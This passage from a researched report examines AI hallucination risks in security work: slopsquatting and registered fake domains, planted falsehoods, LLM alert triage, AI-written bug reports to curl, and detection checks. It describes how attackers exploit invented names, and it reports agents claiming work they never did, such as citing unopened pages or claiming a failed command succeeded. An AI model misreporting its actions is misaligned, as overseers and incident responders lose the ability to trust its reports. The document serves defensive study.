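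*Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Softjourn whose agent recommended a malicious package under an invented name. The company required a manual check of any AI-suggested package, and the engineer stopped after seeing that the repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads. The anecdote is plausible, but it comes from a company blog and has no independent confirmation. To prove that an attack of this kind succeeded, investigators would need a record of both the model's answer and the installation.

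### Invented web addresses and contact details

Models also invent web addresses, and anyone can register an unused domain, the part of an address that identifies the site. If the model sends the water company's developer to a made-up support site for Norvane, a criminal who has registered its domain can ask for the developer's password there. The domain will have no history of abuse, so filters that block known malicious sites may let it through.

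Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this in *Phantom Squatting* with 685,339 prompts about 913 brands. Two small models from 2025 produced 2.1 million different addresses. About 37% led nowhere, and 0.6% were already known to be malicious. Unit 42 designed the prompts to provoke errors, so ordinary questions should produce fewer.

Unit 42 also reports about 250,000 unregistered domains that attackers could claim. This figure is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown, in which only 10.8% of the dead addresses, about 87,600, were on unregistered domains. The rest were non-existent pages or subdomains of real sites, which only the sites' owners can create.

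Criminals later registered some of the domains. On 8 March 2026, the models generated addresses on a domain resembling that of a national postal service's online marketplace. On 31 March, someone registered the domain and set up a site to steal payment details. In another case, someone registered the domain 51 days after the models generated it.

These cases show that models can produce addresses that criminals go on to use. Unit 42 presents them as active exploitation of AI errors, but gives no evidence that the criminals got the names from a model or that victims arrived through one. In a case involving a bank in the United Arab Emirates, the criminals had registered the domain 11 months before Unit 42's models generated it. The domain was the bank's name followed by "business", which is easy to think of without AI. Unit 42 also did not compare its list with similar domains that the models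 had not produced, so some matches may be coincidences. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against this threat, so it has an interest in making it look serious.

The same attack can work with an email address if the model invents the domain, since whoever registers the domain can receive the mail. If the model invents only the mailbox, as in support@ followed by Norvane's real domain, an outsider can't claim it. Phone numbers are harder to exploit because a criminal usually can't choose an exact number. A criminal could more easily publish a number they already control on web pages that a model might find.

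### Planted falsehoods

In that last case, the criminal chooses the false information and waits for a model to repeat it. A team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden invented a disease called bixonimania to test how easily this can happen. In 2024, they published blog posts and two fake papers claiming that blue light from screens caused the disease, which made people's eyes sore and darkened the skin around them. The papers included warnings that would be obvious to human readers, including an author from a non-existent university and thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy, from *Star Trek*.

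Chatbots repeated the claims anyway. Microsoft Copilot called bixonimania an intriguing and relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Human authors also cited one of the fake papers in a medical journal article, which the journal later retracted. After the science magazine *Nature* described the experiment in April 2026, several chatbots began answering correctly.

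In the norvane-telemetry case, the model invents a name and the attacker has to discover it, whereas researchers made up the bixonimania claim and the models repeated it. A model that invented fewer facts would reduce the first problem but not necessarily the second, since it could still rely on a bad source. Checking that a source exists would not catch the bixonimania claim either, because the fake papers did exist.

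An invented name can also look more real as it is copied. Once react-codeshift was in 237 repositories, an agent searching for evidence that the package existed would have found plenty of files that mentioned it, all of which traced back to the same mistake.

### Defences and their limits

The usual advice, to check that a package exists before installing it, gives false reassurance once an attacker has registered the name, because the check then succeeds. If the package doesn't exist, the installation would fail anyway. A name that is free today may be registered later, so an old command in a set of instructions can become dangerous without anyone changing it. Among Churilov's unpublished names that gained an owner, the median delay was 89 days.

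A model can also suggest a real package that is wrong for the task. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had listed as invented and found all four on PyPI. One was "tabula", which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats text tables and was last released in 2012; the right one is tabula-py. A better check than whether a package exists would be whether its publisher is the one the developer expects. For norvane-telemetry, that means asking Norvane.

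Changes to the model can make it invent fewer names. In the 2026 test of eight models, retrieval cut the rate from 24.7% to 11.5%. Spracklen and colleagues retrained a DeepSeek model on answers without invented packages, and its rate fell from 16.1% to 2.7%. But the share of problems it solved on a standard programming test also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names as the model writes them to eliminate non-existent ones. If such a system accepts every name in the registry, it will also accept one that an attacker has registered.

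An approved list restricts developers and agents to packages that someone has already examined. It would block norvane-telemetry whether or not an attacker had registered it. Spracklen and colleagues consider such lists more effective than checking whether a package exists, but blunt and in constant need of updating. An attacker's package can still get onto the list if the reviewer only checks that it exists.

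Approving a package doesn't guarantee that its later versions are safe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that in September 2026 an attacker used a maintainer's account to publish a malicious version of a legitimate npm package. The release had a valid signed record of where it was built, but such a record can't show whether the code is malicious. An attacker who publishes a package under an invented name could also obtain a valid record for it.

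Pinning a version means recording which release to install, often in a lockfile, so that a new malicious release does not arrive automatically. Pinning does not protect a developer who is installing a bad package for the first time. If the developer pins the criminal's norvane-telemetry, every colleague who uses the lockfile will install the same malicious code. After the September attack, the security company CloudSEK advised treating any lockfile that pinned the bad release as a sign of possible compromise.

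A waiting period blocks packages and releases until they reach a certain age, which gives researchers time to find malware. The malicious release in September was the latest version for less than 36 minutes. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), researchers detected another in October, in a package from the cloud company Tensorlake, about 11 minutes after publication. A one-day wait would have avoided both, but it would also delay urgent security fixes unless the company using it allowed exceptions.

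However, both attacks used existing packages, which security companies may watch more closely than obscure new ones. Lanyado's empty package stayed available for at least three months and would have passed a one-week wait. An attacker could publish something harmless, let it age and add malicious code later. The waiting period therefore has to apply to each new release as well as to the package itself.

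Registries can use their logs to see which nonexistent packages people and agents try to install most often, an approach discussed with Larson in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*. A registry could block those names or reserve them, as Eriksen did with react-codeshift. The logs need protection because an attacker could use them to choose which names to register first.

Monitoring works best for names that recur. Spracklen and colleagues found more than 200,000 invented names, far too many for anyone to register defensively, and a name that nobody has requested yet won't be in the logs. When Churilov gave PyPI's security team an early list of names that all five models invented, the team replied that its existing rules left 41 of them open to registration.

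## False findings in cybersecurity work and automated workflows

If a developer at the water company installed a malicious package, the security team would probably learn of it from an alert, such as one showing that the developer's computer had contacted an unfamiliar server at three in the morning. Monitoring software also raises alerts about backups, new laptops and engineers on holiday, and somebody has to decide which ones matter. Language models now do part of that work, and their mistakes can waste the team's time or leave an intruder in the network.

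### From alert to response

A false AI answer has different effects at each stage of a security operations team's work. In triage, an analyst closes an alert or escalates it. The team then investigates escalated alerts to find out what happened and which machines and accounts were affected. In the response stage, the team stops the attack, removes the intruder and restores normal service.

| Stage | If a model invents a detail | If a model leaves out a detail |
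|---|---|---|
| Triage | The unfamiliar server "belongs to a known criminal group", so analysts spend a night on a harmless update. | The summary omits that the developer had just installed a new package, so an analyst closes the alert. |
| Investigation | The team searches a second computer that the attacker never touched. | Nobody notices that the attacker copied the developer's password. |
| Response | The team shuts down a healthy pump-control server. | The team cleans the computer, but the attacker logs back in with the password. |

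*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI systems that investigate incidents, weights missed attacks more heavily than false alarms because a missed attacker keeps access, while a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but does no direct harm to security. This reasoning holds while a person decides how to respond to the alarm. But Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding* that once software acts on alarms by itself, a false one can interrupt a working service.

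Security teams use models for triage because they have too many alerts to read. *CORTEX* (2025) reports that there are often tens of thousands a day and cites estimates of the false share that range from 40–45% in industry reports to nearly 99% in academic research. If 99% are false, a program that closed every alert would be right 99% of the time and miss every attack. A useful test therefore has to report how many attacks a model misses as well as how many false alarms it raises.

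### Attacks that models dismissed

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, on 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded network activity. An attack had caused 225 of the alerts, and the other 1,022 were harmless. The model could search the surrounding logs before closing or escalating each alert.

The researchers tried five common ways of organising the model's work. The simplest, a single pass with up to three searches, did best, but it still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70.2%. False alarms were much rarer. Judging by its scores, the simplest approach escalated only one harmless alert.

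Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. In one approach, which chose each search based on the last result, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records and 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may mean only that the model searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine. Some attacks may also leave fewer traces, which would make them harder to recognise, so the empty searches may not explain the whole gap.

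Asking the model to review its own decisions made them less accurate. One method corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. Another, in which the model wrote and answered questions to check its decisions, corrected 25 but made 132 correct ones wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system, AIDA, that separates these jobs. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a decision. A second agent challenges that decision after seeing the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning. A judge then makes the final decision or asks for more searches, and it requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, slightly more than the 18.0% that came from the attack.

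The 3.1% may not carry over to other networks. The researchers designed AIDA around failures on these same alerts. In addition, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules about web-server errors, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts (2.2%) and raised no false alarms. The obvious pattern in the attacks makes the failures of the five ordinary approaches look worse, but it also makes AIDA's result weak evidence that it would catch a subtle intruder.

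Models did better in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026). On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised every real attack and dismissed 46 of 50 false alarms. On another, GPT-5 classified 97.1% of the alerts correctly but missed one of the five real attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, classified only 51.4% correctly because it mistook more than half of the false alarms for attacks. The newer models may explain part of the difference from GPT-4.1's results. But as Tsegai and colleagues note, the test also supplied the relevant recording of network traffic with each alert, whereas GPT-4.1 had to find the evidence itself.

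*SIR-Bench* estimates that experienced human analysts detect about 85–90% of real attacks and correctly reject 70–80% of false alarms. By these rough estimates, GPT-4.1 missed far more attacks than these analysts would but raised far fewer false alarms.

### Wrong dismissals without invented evidence

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated the network of a very large technology company and hid 73 attacks in two days of ordinary activity. Conventional detection software raised alerts for 39 of the attacks. A language model then reviewed each alert and could close it.

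| Review of the alerts | Attacks that still reached analysts | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 22 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, with limits on what it could close | 28 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4 | 27 | 3.3 |

The models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also lost 31% to 44% of the attacks that the software had detected. Every event they cited was in the evidence, even in the answers that dismissed real attacks, so an analyst could not have caught those errors by checking that the cited events existed.

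The limits in the third row let the model close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 90% and the detection software's risk score was below 0.9. Canale also tested a complete system with better detection software, in which the riskiest alerts went straight to analysts. The system detected 127 attacks across three simulations, and the outcome depended on the model's decisions for only 25 of them. Gemini 4 lost none of those 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further simulations, it lost four attacks. These are best-case figures because the simulated company logged everything, which real companies don't do.

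Training can also push a model towards closing alerts, much as accuracy scores push it towards guessing. Canale trained a small open model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm and 0 for sending it to an analyst. For a real attack, the reward was −1 for closing the alert and 0.5 for sending it to an analyst. If p is the chance that an alert is a real attack, the average reward is (1 − p) − p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it on. Closing therefore has the higher average reward whenever p is below 0.4, so the best-scoring model would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack.

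Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it had not seen. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them across six separate runs. Canale considers the reward a likely but unproven explanation. A fivefold penalty for closing an alert about a real attack gave mixed results, partly because the training method compares answers with each other, which largely cancels the size of the penalty.

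### False indicators in threat intelligence

Security teams also use models to extract threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) from published reports. Much of this intelligence consists of indicators that a team can search for in its own network, such as a malicious web address or a file's hash (a string computed from the file's contents).

*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) describes a model that presented a commit ID, which labels one version of a program's source code, as the hash of a malicious file. The two can look exactly alike, so software that checked only the format would accept the ID. An analyst who searched the water company's computers for that hash would find nothing and might conclude that the company was safe. In another example, a model cited an attack technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, with the right number but the wrong name. The number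 refers to tampering with logins on network devices, but the name was for a way around a Windows permission check, so a team that relied on the name would look in the wrong place.

Two tests that predate the current models found broader problems. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 350 reports and found inconsistent answers and poorly calibrated confidence. Neither further training nor worked examples in the prompt solved these problems. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) found that when sources conflicted, models linked the same indicator or attacker inconsistently, so their reconstructions of the attack failed.

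### Invented vulnerabilities at the curl project

curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. In April 2019 the project began to pay rewards, known as bug bounties, to people who reported security flaws. It ended them on 31 January 2026, as its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that month (Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*).

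The curl project had received many worthless reports written with AI. Stenberg's *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* describes invented vulnerabilities, made-up function names and warnings about common programming functions that curl used safely. The reports were long and elaborate, and volunteers had to check each claim by hand. Looking up a made-up function name is quick, but showing that a plausible flaw in real code does not exist takes much longer.

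Stenberg tried other remedies first, according to LWN, a news site about free software. He had people declare on a form whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. According to the project's documentation, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, bounties gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems. A person who submits a hundred reports loses almost nothing if 99 are false, because the volunteers do the checking.

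Within months, the reports sent to curl improved. The share that the project confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to about 15–16%, while the number of reports doubled, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of an April post by Stenberg. Asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox and other projects saw the same improvement, which supports his explanation, since curl's bounty did not affect them. Ending the bounty may still have put off some of curl's worst reporters.

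AI tools also found real flaws when the curl project used them itself. In May, Stenberg said several of them had led to two to three hundred bug fixes over eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. A scan with Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the curl team accepted only one. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentioned, and one was an ordinary bug.

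In November 2026, another Anthropic service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| The reverse of the truth | 1 | 2% |

Of these findings, 89% were false when counted as vulnerabilities, but only 9% were false when counted as problems worth fixing. Most exaggerated the danger of a real mistake, and few were invented. The team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the confirmed share. The last claim in the table was the most dangerous because its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. A maintainer noticed this, but an agent with permission to apply fixes might have applied it.

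Stenberg reports that invented reports have almost disappeared since the spring of 2026 and that the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far that year. Every report in recent months involved AI to some extent. One release in October fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including one of high severity, a rating the project had used only twice since 2021 (Stenberg, 2026, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*). The single flaw confirmed from the Mythos scan in May was therefore a poor guide to how many flaws the code contained, although some of those found later may have been in new code.

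Accurate reports can overwhelm a team too. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *26th May 2026* (Willison, 2026). The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July to recover.

### Planning a response that can abstain

A false finding does the most damage when someone acts on it. In *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) propose a method for deciding when to use a model's suggestion during recovery from an attack. They call an action hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time until recovery. Examples would include patching a vulnerability that does not exist or shutting down a server that the attacker never touched.

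The method repeats four steps until the system has recovered:

1. The model reads the logs, a description of the system and the actions taken so far, then proposes several possible next actions.
2. For each one, the model predicts how much longer the recovery will take after that action.
3. The software measures how closely the predictions agree.
4. If they agree closely enough, the software recommends the action with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise it abstains and gets outside feedback on that action, from a security expert or a trial in a digital twin (a virtual copy of the network). The feedback goes into the model's input, and the model proposes new actions.

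The measure of agreement, or consistency, is

λ = exp(−(β/N) × Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²)

where N is the number of proposed actions, Tᵢ is the predicted recovery time after action i, T̄ is the average prediction and β sets how heavily disagreement counts. Perfect agreement gives λ = 1. Hammar and colleagues used three actions and β = 0.9, and abstained unless λ was above 0.9. If the predictions are that recovery will take 5, 5 and 6 more steps, λ is about 0.82 and the software abstains. With whole-number predictions, it acts only when all three are the same.

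The formula compares predicted times, not the actions themselves. If a model proposed both disconnecting the remote-access server and leaving it online, and predicted five more steps in each case, λ would be 1 despite the contradiction. The same model also makes all the predictions, so a mistake that affects them equally goes undetected.

### What the guarantee covers

Hammar and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold limits how often the software acts on a hallucination. To set it, a team collects n past cases in which the model's preferred action was hallucinated and calculates the score λ for each. The team then chooses κ, the largest acceptable chance that the software will act in such a case, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − κ), rounded up.

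With 100 cases and κ = 5%, the threshold is the 96th-lowest score. The score of a new hallucinated case is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 places among the old scores, and five of those places are above the threshold. The software therefore has a 5/101 chance of acting, just under 5%.

Software that acts on only 5% of hallucinated proposals can still have more than 5% of its recommendations be hallucinated, because that share also depends on how many of the proposals are hallucinated. Suppose the software also acts on 60% of good proposals. If 20 of every 100 proposals are hallucinated, it acts on 1 of them and 48 good ones, so about 2% of its recommendations are bad. If 80 are hallucinated, it acts on 4 of them and 12 good ones, so 25% of its recommendations are bad.

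The guarantee also assumes that cases are independent and that new ones come from the same distribution as old ones. Attackers change their methods, so a threshold based on last year's ransomware may not suit this year's. The guarantee would hold even if λ had nothing to do with hallucination, but the software would then abstain on about 95% of good proposals as well, so tests are needed to show whether the method is useful.

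Another theorem limits how much a model loses by not choosing the best action while it learns from feedback. Over K rounds, the expected total loss is at most C√(|A| K ln K), where |A| is the number of possible actions and C is a constant, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as K grows. The theorem assumes that the feedback is unbiased and that the model chooses each action with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence. Hammar and colleagues make the second assumption for the sake of the theory, and real models may not satisfy it.

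The researchers tested the method on 25 recorded incidents with a small version of DeepSeek-R1 they had trained for the task. Recovery took 12.02 actions on average, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three much larger models used without the method. Without abstention, the rate of hallucinated actions rose from 2% to 6%. The software requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary.

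The results support abstention, but the comparison with Gemini also reflects the special training and the feedback. The researchers counted actions rather than minutes, and they wrote the model recovery plans themselves. In the tests, the feedback explained why an action would or would not work. A water company may lack such feedback when the software abstains, because it may have no digital twin of its pumps and its only expert may be unavailable.

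### Errors that pass from one model to another

In an automated workflow, one model's output often becomes the next one's evidence. Suppose one model summarises the remote-access logs, a second uses the summary to decide whether to close the alert, and a third writes to the duty manager. If the decisive evidence is a new administrator account, and the summary omits it 20% of the time, the second model will lack that evidence just as often, however capable it is. Running three copies of the second model would not help, because they would all receive the same summary.

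Some developers have several agents debate a question in the hope that they will correct one another. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, using agents that were not trying to deceive anyone. They gave some of the agents a false passage relevant to the question, without warning that it might be wrong. The questions covered common sense, general knowledge and everyday moral judgements, and the researchers used three open-weight models.

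A model working alone lost between 12 and 43 percentage points of accuracy when it read a false passage related to the question. The largest loss was for GLM-4.7-Flash on ETHICS, a set of moral judgements. False passages about unrelated subjects usually lowered accuracy by 6 points or less.

When all three agents in a debate read the false passage, accuracy fell by 14 to 47 points, depending on the model and the questions. When only one read it, the other two often protected the result, but not because of the discussion. On ETHICS, debate was 7 to 12 points less accurate than a majority vote among three copies that never communicated, one of which had read the same passage. The misinformed copy could persuade the others during a debate but was outvoted when they answered separately.

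When the group took its answer from the last speaker, the misinformed agent's answer became the group's answer in 24% to 62% of cases if that agent spoke last and in at most 17% if it spoke first. In an office workflow, the last speaker is often the model that writes the final report.

Debate did help when most of the agents were misinformed. With two or three misinformed agents, it beat the vote by up to 24 points for two of the models, though it did not undo the damage. Agents at work are often in this position because they tend to share the same folder or summary. These figures are close to a worst case because the researchers used only false passages that two models had confirmed as supporting the intended wrong answer. On two of the three question sets, such passages lowered a single model's accuracy three to seven times as much as the other false passages did.

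One sentence added to the prompt warned that the extra information might be unreliable. This recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when agents voted and up to 28 when the last speaker decided, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the information was true. An extra agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never improved accuracy, perhaps because the others had already stated their answers.

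Becker and colleagues also cite a digital forensics test by Devharsh Trivedi. The test gave AI models an examiner's interpretation of file timestamps that relied on a false assumption about how Windows 10 records them. The models had the information needed to reject the interpretation, but most confirmed it. An investigator could then record a model's answer as a second opinion that agreed with the examiner's, although both relied on the same false assumption.

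### Reports of work that nobody did

An agent's report of its own work can also be false. The model may generate "I removed the administrator account" because that sentence usually follows an instruction to remove one, even if the command failed. The next agent, or the duty manager, would then close the incident with the intruder's account still active.

A citation implies that somebody consulted the page, but the research agent opened only 19% of the pages it cited. The Mythos scan of curl is a weaker example of a claimed check that did not happen, because the inspection it reported may well have taken place. The scan's report stated that every finding had been "re-verified by direct source inspection", yet the curl team confirmed only one of its five vulnerabilities. The team rejected three because curl's documentation described the behaviour, which someone reading only the source code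 could miss. Still, a maintainer who took "re-verified" to mean an independent check would have been wrong.

Logs of an agent's actions are better evidence than its summary if they record the result of each command. In their triage experiment, Tsegai and colleagues kept the server's error message when a search failed and separately recorded searches that ran but found nothing. An agent could describe either result as "no suspicious activity found". To check the administrator account, the duty manager could get a current list of accounts directly from the server.

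## Which checks catch false and missing information

A list of accounts that comes directly from the server is an independent check on an agent's report, because the agent's mistakes can't affect it. Many automated checks are less independent because they compare a model's answer with more output from the same model or a similar one. These checks take seconds and need no expert, but they find only some errors and miss others however often someone runs them.

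### Disagreement between runs

A model with no stored fact often gives different answers when someone repeats a question. Software can treat that variation as a warning, but it has to ignore differences in wording, since "The certificate has lapsed" and "Norvane's certification is no longer current" mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.

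Their software asks the same question several times, usually ten. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which it tests with a language model or a smaller program built for the purpose. In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also describes, p is the share of answers in a group, and semantic entropy is a sum over all the groups:

H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose that in ten answers about Norvane's certificate, five call it current, three call it lapsed and two deny that it ever existed. The entropy H is then −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. H would reach its maximum, 2.30, if all ten answers had different meanings. It would be 0 if they all called the certificate current, even if Norvane never had one.

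Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random draw of tokens. They say it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.79, meaning that a wrong answer scored higher than a right one 79% of the time. Ordinary entropy, which treats every change of wording as a different answer, had an AUC of 0.69.

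The grouping can also raise false alarms. In some answers, a model dated the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service to 1998, and in others to 1 October 1998. The software counted these as two meanings and flagged the answer as uncertain, although the dates were compatible.

For longer texts, the software splits the answer into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and asks the model those questions. If an assessment contained 40 claims and the software wrote two questions for each claim and asked each question three times, it would need 240 extra answers.

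Semantic entropy did much worse in *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 16 detection methods. On question answering with four small open models, its AUC was only 0.59 to 0.66. A simpler measure, based on the token probabilities of a single answer, scored 0.67 to 0.76. The comparison did not exactly repeat the original test, because it asked each question five times instead of ten and used GPT-4o-mini to decide which answers were right. Programs trained to recognise errors from a model's internal activity often did better, but most users of commercial models have no access to that activity.

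Abdeen and colleagues developed diversion decoding, which needs fewer repetitions. The software records the model's most probable answer, then makes the model answer again while rejecting any word that leads back to the first answer. If a model asked for the capital of France keeps generating words that lead back to "Paris", this suggests confidence. If it switches easily to another answer, the first was probably a guess. A small program, trained on 1,300 questions with known answers, turns this resistance into a score.

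On two Llama 2 models, diversion decoding had AUCs of 0.75 and 0.78, compared with 0.72 for semantic entropy on both. It generated a median of 3.6 times as many tokens as the original answer, whereas generating ten samples takes about ten times as many. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the test used short trivia answers. A model would also be hard to divert from a false answer it strongly favours, so the check could miss that error. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) proposes comparing the pattern of uncertainty across an answer's tokens with the pattern in faithful answers, which requires no extra questions.

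Measures of this kind may be least useful where one invented claim leads to another. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that semantic entropy in small Qwen3 models was 28% to 34% lower for invented claims that directly followed another than for the first in a run. There were nearly four times as many of these later claims as first ones. Once a model has falsely stated that Norvane holds a certificate, a certificate number and an auditor's name are natural continuations, so the model's uncertainty falls. An analyst who sees a warning beside one claim should also check the claims after it.

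Scoring each claim in the six-line incident summary would also not reveal the missing administrator account, because the summary contains no claim about it.

### Retrieval and citations

A citation lets the reader check a claim against a source the model did not write. Retrieval makes this easier by giving the model real documents to cite, but the model can still misreport them. The Stanford-led study found errors in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research tools, but those tools are now old. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) provide newer results in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* They built eight research systems from two search methods and four models, and tested them on 317 questions about the EU's data-protection regulation and a national civil code.

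Between 8% and 48% of the answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, depending on the system and the body of law. GPT-5 with a keyword search had the lowest rates, 8% on the civil code and 20% on data protection. Only 1.5% of its data-protection claims were faulty, but its answers averaged about 18 claims each. Replacing the keyword search with one that matched passages by meaning raised the share of faulty answers from 20% to 36%, so an organisation has to test the model and the search together.

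Das and colleagues also counted answers with claims that the evidence directly contradicted. For some systems this count exceeds the total that should include it, so it is hard to interpret. Their systems used older models, and commercial products may do better or worse.

The easiest way to check a citation is to see whether the source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 models in which between 14% and 95% of references were invented, so this check can catch many errors. But a failed search does not prove that a model invented the source. The same paper cites a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that most suspicious references in computing education research papers were ordinary mistakes or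 valid variants, though 30 contained invented information.

A real source may also fail to support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 real citations that models gave in answers to biomedical research questions. Only 37% fully supported the claim, 47% supported part of it and 16% pointed to the wrong paper. A model made these judgements, and a different model put the share of wrong papers at 11%. The problem is also common in court. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public list of 2,203 legal matters involving AI hallucinations, and 933 of those matters included a real authority that did not support the argument.

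In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether AI agents can do this checking. They planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs written before 2022 and added model-written summaries of court rulings. The agents could search the web and a free database of US court opinions.

| Agent | Planted errors found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 41% |
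| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63% | 76% |

For every 100 errors, the GPT-5 agent would find about 84 and raise about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code would find about 63 and raise about 20. A law firm with a clerk to investigate every flag might prefer GPT-5, but a busy clerk might start ignoring its flags. Half of the brief excerpts contained a planted error. Real filings probably contain fewer errors, so a larger share of the flags would be false.

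The GPT-5 agent found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated rulings but only 53% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. The agents also flagged some correct citations as invented when the free database did not list them. Of 132 such citations, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% and the GPT-5 agent flagged 25%. The GPT-5 agent needed about 15 steps per excerpt, although the median excerpt had only two citations and the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000.

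Sometimes none of the retrieved sources is right. Demir tested this with 5,314 passages from US court opinions that each cited an earlier case. The models had to choose which of five rulings the passage referred to, or answer that none fitted. For 1,670 passages, Demir had replaced the correct option with a similar ruling from another case. Six ordinary language models still picked a ruling for 38% to 86% of these passages. They ran with little or no reasoning, so they might do better with more. If Norvane's folder contained a certificate for a company with a similar name, a model could make the same mistake and cite a genuine certificate for the wrong company.

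### Exact matching

Dates, serial numbers and amounts are easier to check than statements, because ordinary software can compare them character by character. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that does this for reports on damaged medical devices. The system treats 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date but flags any change to a device's identifier. Free text has no exact form to match, so the system calculates how similar each statement is to the source material.

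The system compares the report with its source in both directions. An item found only in the report may be an invention, and an item found only in the source may be an omission. Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each part of the system 100 times by deliberately adding invented content or leaving content out.

| Content | Inventions found | Omissions found |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
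| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Free-text statements | 72% | 65% |

The right-hand column is unusual because few of the other automated checks measure omissions. How useful that measurement is depends on the task. A damage report should include most of the details that the expert enters. The water company's forty pages of logs, however, contain hundreds of times, addresses and account names, and a six-line summary should leave out nearly all of them. If a system flagged every missing item, the new administrator account would be one entry in a list of hundreds, and a reader could easily miss it.

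The company could instead write a rule that any account created during an incident must appear in the summary. Sigloch and Benzmüller apply similar rules before their model starts writing. For example, the model can't describe the damage unless the expert has entered the device's category and either its type and serial number or the party involved and a description of the damage. These rules caught every missing requirement in the tests, but a rule covers only the omissions somebody anticipated.

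Exact matching can also miss errors in how facts relate to each other. If a summary swapped the times of the login and the password reset, both times would still be in the logs, and software that looked up each one separately would accept them. Matching also can't detect errors in the source itself, so a certificate number copied correctly from Norvane's outdated brochure would pass.

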